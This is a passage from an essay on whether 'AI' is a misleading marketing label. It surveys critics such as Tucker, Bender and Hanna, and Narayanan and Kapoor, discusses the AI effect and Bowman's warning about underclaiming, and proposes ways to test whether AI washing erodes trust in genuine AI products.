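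McDermott's argument assumes that names mislead people. The experiment by Hou and colleagues counts against a broad version of that premise, because readers' opinions hardly changed when articles described a model as "thinking". But McDermott worried most about researchers fooling themselves, which the experiment did not test. He also wasn't asking anyone to rename the field. In the passage quoted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), he treats the programmer as guilty only "until proven innocent", so a programmer can justify a program's name by showing that the program works.

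*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* revives his advice and coins the word "glosslighting" for using a term with a narrow technical definition to evoke its everyday meaning, then retreating to the definition when someone objects. A fan maker could do this by advertising an "AI" that cares for the family's comfort, then telling a regulator that "AI" only means making decisions by computation. The paper argues that speakers are responsible for a foreseeable misunderstanding even if they didn't intend it, and that a footnote doesn't remove that responsibility.

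#### Georgetown's privacy centre

In March 2022 the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law announced that it would stop using "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning". Its director, Tucker (2022), in *Artifice and Intelligence*, gave these reasons:

1. The public does not know what AI is and assumes that it is smarter than they are.
2. The term helps to keep people ignorant, because writers use it in place of descriptions that an average person could understand.
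3. Companies and governments that want more power benefit when people don't try to understand the technology.
4. An organisation that wants to expose the technology's harms should therefore describe it instead of calling it AI.

The argument depends on the claim about what the public believes. Tucker took it from a 2021 research brief by the FrameWorks Institute, whose researchers found that people think of predictive algorithms as a kind of divination. Participants talked about giving an algorithm "good data" but didn't seem to recognise that someone had built it. Conversations like these are good for discovering misconceptions, but not for measuring how common they are. Tully and colleagues' results support the claim only partly, since people who knew less about AI saw it as more magical but rated it as less capable. Neither study shows that the word "AI" causes the problem, and a "face-matching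 algorithm" might seem just as mysterious.

Part of the statement is out of date. Tucker saw no sign of a computer that people would reliably mistake for a human, but in a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges who held five-minute conversations picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character.

Her rules for writers are useful even to someone who rejects her reasons. She asks writers to describe the technology as specifically as possible, say what company secrecy prevents them from knowing, name the company responsible, and attribute actions to people instead of machines. For example, instead of "employers are using AI to analyze workers' emotions," she would say that employers use software "advertised as" able to label emotions, and that the sellers keep the method secret. A journalist who can't inspect an "AI fan" could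 use the same wording.

#### *The AI Con*

Bender and Hanna, in *The AI Con* (2025), want to make the public and decision-makers resistant to hype. Bender is a linguist and Hanna a sociologist. Across the book, interviews and Bender's later writing, the argument about the word runs roughly as follows:

1. "AI" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies.
2. Putting them under one name creates the impression of a single machine that can learn anything.
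3. The name also attributes a human quality, intelligence, to software.
4. Both impressions help companies to sell, so it would be better to name each system after its purpose.

Creative Good's *Let's call AI something else* (2025) quotes the bluntest version of the argument for dropping the word, that AI "is a marketing term". In an interview reported by GeekWire, Bender gave "automatic transcription" as an example of a plain description. A buyer might expect the same system to do much more than transcribe if it were sold as "artificial intelligence".

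Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, explains how one product could profit from another's reputation. People make sense of language by imagining the mind behind it, so a fluent chatbot seems to have one. Sellers of different systems can then benefit from this impression because their products are also called "AI". Researchers could test this by letting a random half of the participants use an impressive chatbot before everyone rates an "AI fan" and an "automatic fan". If Bender is right, using the chatbot should raise ratings of the "AI fan" more than ratings of the "automatic fan".

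She is right that a fan and a program that predicts the shapes of proteins are separate, purpose-built systems. Her claim is no longer true of the largest language models, because a single model can translate, write code and describe photographs. A word can also be useful even if it covers very different things. "Medicine" covers both aspirin and chemotherapy, and people manage by asking which medicine is meant.

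The publisher's description of the book also says that computers are "definitely not" about to become better than humans at everything. That is a forecast about the technology, and objections to the word "AI" cannot support it.

### Narrowing it

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that people need to say which AI they mean. They imagine a world where "vehicle" is the only word for any means of transport, and people argue about whether vehicles harm the environment without noticing that some mean bicycles and others mean trucks. They mainly distinguish generative AI from predictive AI, by which they mean systems that forecast what will happen to people so that institutions can make decisions about them.

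1. Generative AI has made real and rapid progress, though it is often unreliable and easy to misuse.
2. Predictive AI often fails to do what its sellers promise, because people's lives depend on events that are not in the data.
3. Progress in one is therefore weak evidence about the other, and buyers should judge them separately.

The factual premise is that people's futures are hard to predict. The best-known evidence is a contest that Matthew Salganik and colleagues described in 2020. They gave 160 teams data on thousands of American families, with thousands of variables for each, and asked them to predict outcomes such as a child's school grades at 15. The best entries were only slightly better than a simple regression with four variables. Newer methods might do somewhat better, but they can't use information that nobody collected. But predictions can be wrong about many individuals and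 still be valuable, as in lending.

The distinction between generative and predictive AI concerns what a system is used for rather than how it works, since one language model can both draft a letter and rank job applicants. It doesn't help much with appliances, because a washing machine that estimates a load neither generates content nor predicts anyone's future.

To decide whether something is AI, Narayanan and Kapoor also ask three questions, which Bender quotes: whether the task would take a person creative effort or training, whether the system's behaviour emerged indirectly, for instance from examples, rather than being specified directly by the developer, and whether the system makes decisions with some autonomy and flexibility. A fan that follows one written rule fails at least the first two. Ali Alkhatib, another critic whom Bender cites, objects that such criteria miss the point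 because AI is a project to move authority from individuals to centralised power. His objection matters more for software that decides who gets welfare benefits than for a fan.

### One product claim, rewritten

A seller can narrow the word "AI" by adding a description. Suppose an advertisement for a washing machine promises "AI-powered washing for perfect results every time". The table replaces that promise with four statements, using invented figures.

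| What the buyer needs to know | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| Task | "Estimates how long your load needs to wash." |
| Method | "Uses a small neural network that we trained on 12,000 washes. It does not learn from your laundry." |
| Tested result | "In 200 test loads from 40 homes, the estimate was within five minutes of the time needed for 170 loads. A fixed 55-minute wash was that close for 150." |
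| Human role | "You choose the programme and can change the time. None of our staff see or adjust your wash." |

The comparison with a fixed wash is an important part of the claim, because a success rate of 85% is less impressive if a timer would achieve 75%. The statement about staff would be unnecessary for most washing machines, but customers of a shopping app or a drive-through ordering system have good reason to want it.

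The new claim is much longer and gives the seller more to prove. It could still mislead if the company chose easy loads, so the seller should also say who ran the test. On a small label, the task and the result are the most useful parts. The method could go on a web page, where a reviewer or regulator would look for it. The seller could also put "AI" back in front of "estimates" without making the claim less accurate.

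### Keeping the word

Few people have published a defence of the word, perhaps because those who use it see no need for one. thudfactor's *Should we even call it AI?*, a post on a personal blog, concedes that the term is vague but answers the question in its title with "yes", partly because the game industry has used "AI" for simulated reasoning for decades. A fuller case would go like this:

1. The field was broad from the start, so sellers have not corrupted a precise original meaning.
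2. A seller can be truthful about a product without naming its method.
3. Buyers need to know how well a product works more than they need to know its architecture.
4. Regulators should therefore pursue false claims about performance and tolerate a loose use of "AI".

Bender agrees that the term was always broad but draws the opposite conclusion. In her account, the Dartmouth proposers wanted a name that would cover diverse problems and appeal to a funder, and that would distance them from cybernetics, Norbert Wiener's study of control and communication. She therefore considers "AI" to have been a marketing term from the beginning. However, the funder also received a proposal that listed the research topics, while a shopper may see only the word "AI" on a box.

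A seller can be truthful without naming a method. "Removes background noise from calls" is a complete and testable description. But it doesn't include the word "AI", so the example shows that the word is unnecessary as much as that it is harmless.

Buyers usually care about performance, but a short test may miss faults, such as an image network mistaking green bath mats for mud. Someone who knows that a washing machine relies on such a network has at least some warning. The method can also affect whether the machine has to send pictures to the maker's servers.

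The case for keeping the word depends mostly on shoppers expecting nothing in particular from "AI". Langer and colleagues' results count against this, because people rated "artificial intelligence" as more capable than an "automated system". It is unclear how many shoppers expect an "AI fan" to learn their habits. If most do, keeping the word would mean accepting a common misunderstanding.

Dropping the word would also have a drawback for people who want to avoid AI, because a company that wrote only "automatic" could hide a trained model from them.

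### The AI effect

People tend to stop calling a method AI once it works reliably. Researchers call this habit the AI effect, and it complicates any definition of AI. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed it up as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". Chess programs, route planners and spam filters began as AI research, and many of their users now think of them as ordinary software. Researchers also sometimes drop the label. According to Bender, work on practical problems such as speech and image processing continued during the AI winters, often without the name "AI".

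Changing the standard for what counts as AI can be reasonable, although people in the field often complain that it is unfair because the label then covers only unfinished work and AI seems never to succeed. In 1950, when Alan Turing proposed his test, a computer that could hold a conversation would have seemed good evidence of thinking. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a chatbot. If someone typed "You hate me", it could swap the pronouns and reply "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it. ELIZA showed that a program can keep up a certain kind of conversation by following simple rules, so people had good reason to stop treating conversation alone as proof of intelligence.

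Appliance sellers reverse the AI effect when they apply the label "AI" to a function that has worked for decades, such as adjusting a fan to the temperature. A successful route planner may therefore lose the label in the same year that a temperature sensor gains it. This makes it difficult to narrow the word to "advanced" methods, because the boundary would have to move every few years. The European Commission's guidelines already have this problem, since they treat long-established use as a reason to exclude some methods.

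### Underclaiming

Critics of hype can also understate what AI systems can do. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) gives several examples of language technology researchers making their best systems sound weaker than they were, often in reaction to hype.

In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that automatically altering the passages in a reading test could fool the best programs but not people. The strongest program they studied fell from a score of 81 to 39. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 69 on the same altered passages, roughly halving the error. Later papers still cited the 2017 result as a fact about "current deep learning systems". Delays in research make such outdated citations more likely. Of the ten papers analysing language models that Bowman sampled from a 2021 conference, none covered a model released after summer 2019.

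Another example is tests built from a model's mistakes. Suppose a model answers 990 of 1,000 questions correctly. It would score zero on a test made up of the other ten, and that score would reveal almost nothing about its general ability.

Bowman also discusses a well-known argument by Bender and Alexander Koller that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. He accepts the argument if "meaning" refers to the relation between language and the outside world. Under that definition, a translation program works without meaning even if it has built a rich model of the world from text. So the argument doesn't predict whether the program will translate well, although other papers have cited it as if it did.

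He thinks such mistakes are dangerous because critics who make them lose credibility. If researchers tell a company that its hiring software understands nothing, but the company finds the software useful, it may also ignore their accurate warning that the software is biased. Underclaiming also leaves governments and researchers unprepared for stronger systems. His examples show that some respected papers underclaimed, but he did not count how often this happened compared with hype, which he also considers a serious problem.

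Bowman recommends that anyone who reports a failure state which model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best current one, and whether someone designed the test to trick it. The advice applies well to tabular data. Grinsztajn and colleagues' finding that tree-based models beat deep networks was sound in 2022, but in September 2026 Prior Labs reported that TabPFN-3.5 was far ahead of the best tuned tree-based models. A bank that relied on the 2022 study to dismiss a supplier's "deep learning" as AI washing could miss a better product.

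Trivial "AI" products might encourage the same mistake among the public. Someone who has bought a disappointing AI toothbrush may conclude that AI is a gimmick, then ignore a warning that criminals can use AI to imitate a relative's voice. That risk is a good reason for critics to fault such products without dismissing AI itself. But dismissing AI can't be the usual reaction in the United States, where most people in recent polls worried about how powerful AI could become.

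### Does AI washing erode trust in genuine AI?

*AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* gives the most detailed version of the usual argument. The argument is that customers who discover that a company exaggerated lose confidence in it and then become sceptical of other companies' AI claims, which makes it harder for honest developers to stand out. The paper is theoretical and draws partly on research into greenwashing. It offers no data for this sequence and says that people's reactions to AI washing "remain underexplored".

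False "AI" labels could hurt honest sellers even if nobody exposes a particular product. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how this happens with used cars when buyers can't tell good ones from bad. Suppose shoppers would pay $20 extra for a fan with a useful trained model, but know that half of all "AI" labels are false, so the label is worth $10 to them on average. If the model costs $12 per fan to provide, the honest maker loses money and removes it, and a larger share of the remaining labels are false. The argument depends on buyers having a fairly accurate idea of how many labels are false, which even regulators don't know. Buyers who are too trusting would keep paying the extra $20, and dishonest makers would profit.

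The longer sequence requires buyers to find out about the false claim, blame AI as well as the seller, and remain suspicious when they next see a product that works. Owners of a fan with a false label rarely find out. In the insurance experiment, people who did find out rated the company that falsely claimed to use AI about the same as one that really used it. But the experiment measured their opinion of that company, not of other companies' AI.

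Notices to customers would allow a better test. The FTC made Workado tell its customers about the case against it, and other sellers may have to do the same. A company with 10,000 customers to notify could tell a random half at once and the rest three months later. In the meantime, researchers could offer all of them a free trial of an unrelated AI tool that works well. If 30% of each group accepted, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.8 percentage points. That would be good evidence that exposing a false claim doesn't put many people off genuine AI, at least in the first three months. If 30% of the customers who had not yet been notified accepted but only 20% of those who had, that would be the first solid evidence for the erosion argument.

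A notice that lowered trust would improve the judgement of a buyer who believed every "AI" label if it led her to ask for test results. To check for this effect, the researchers could also offer a second tool that performs badly and publish test results for both. The notice would harm genuine AI only if people who received it rejected the good tool as readily as the bad one.
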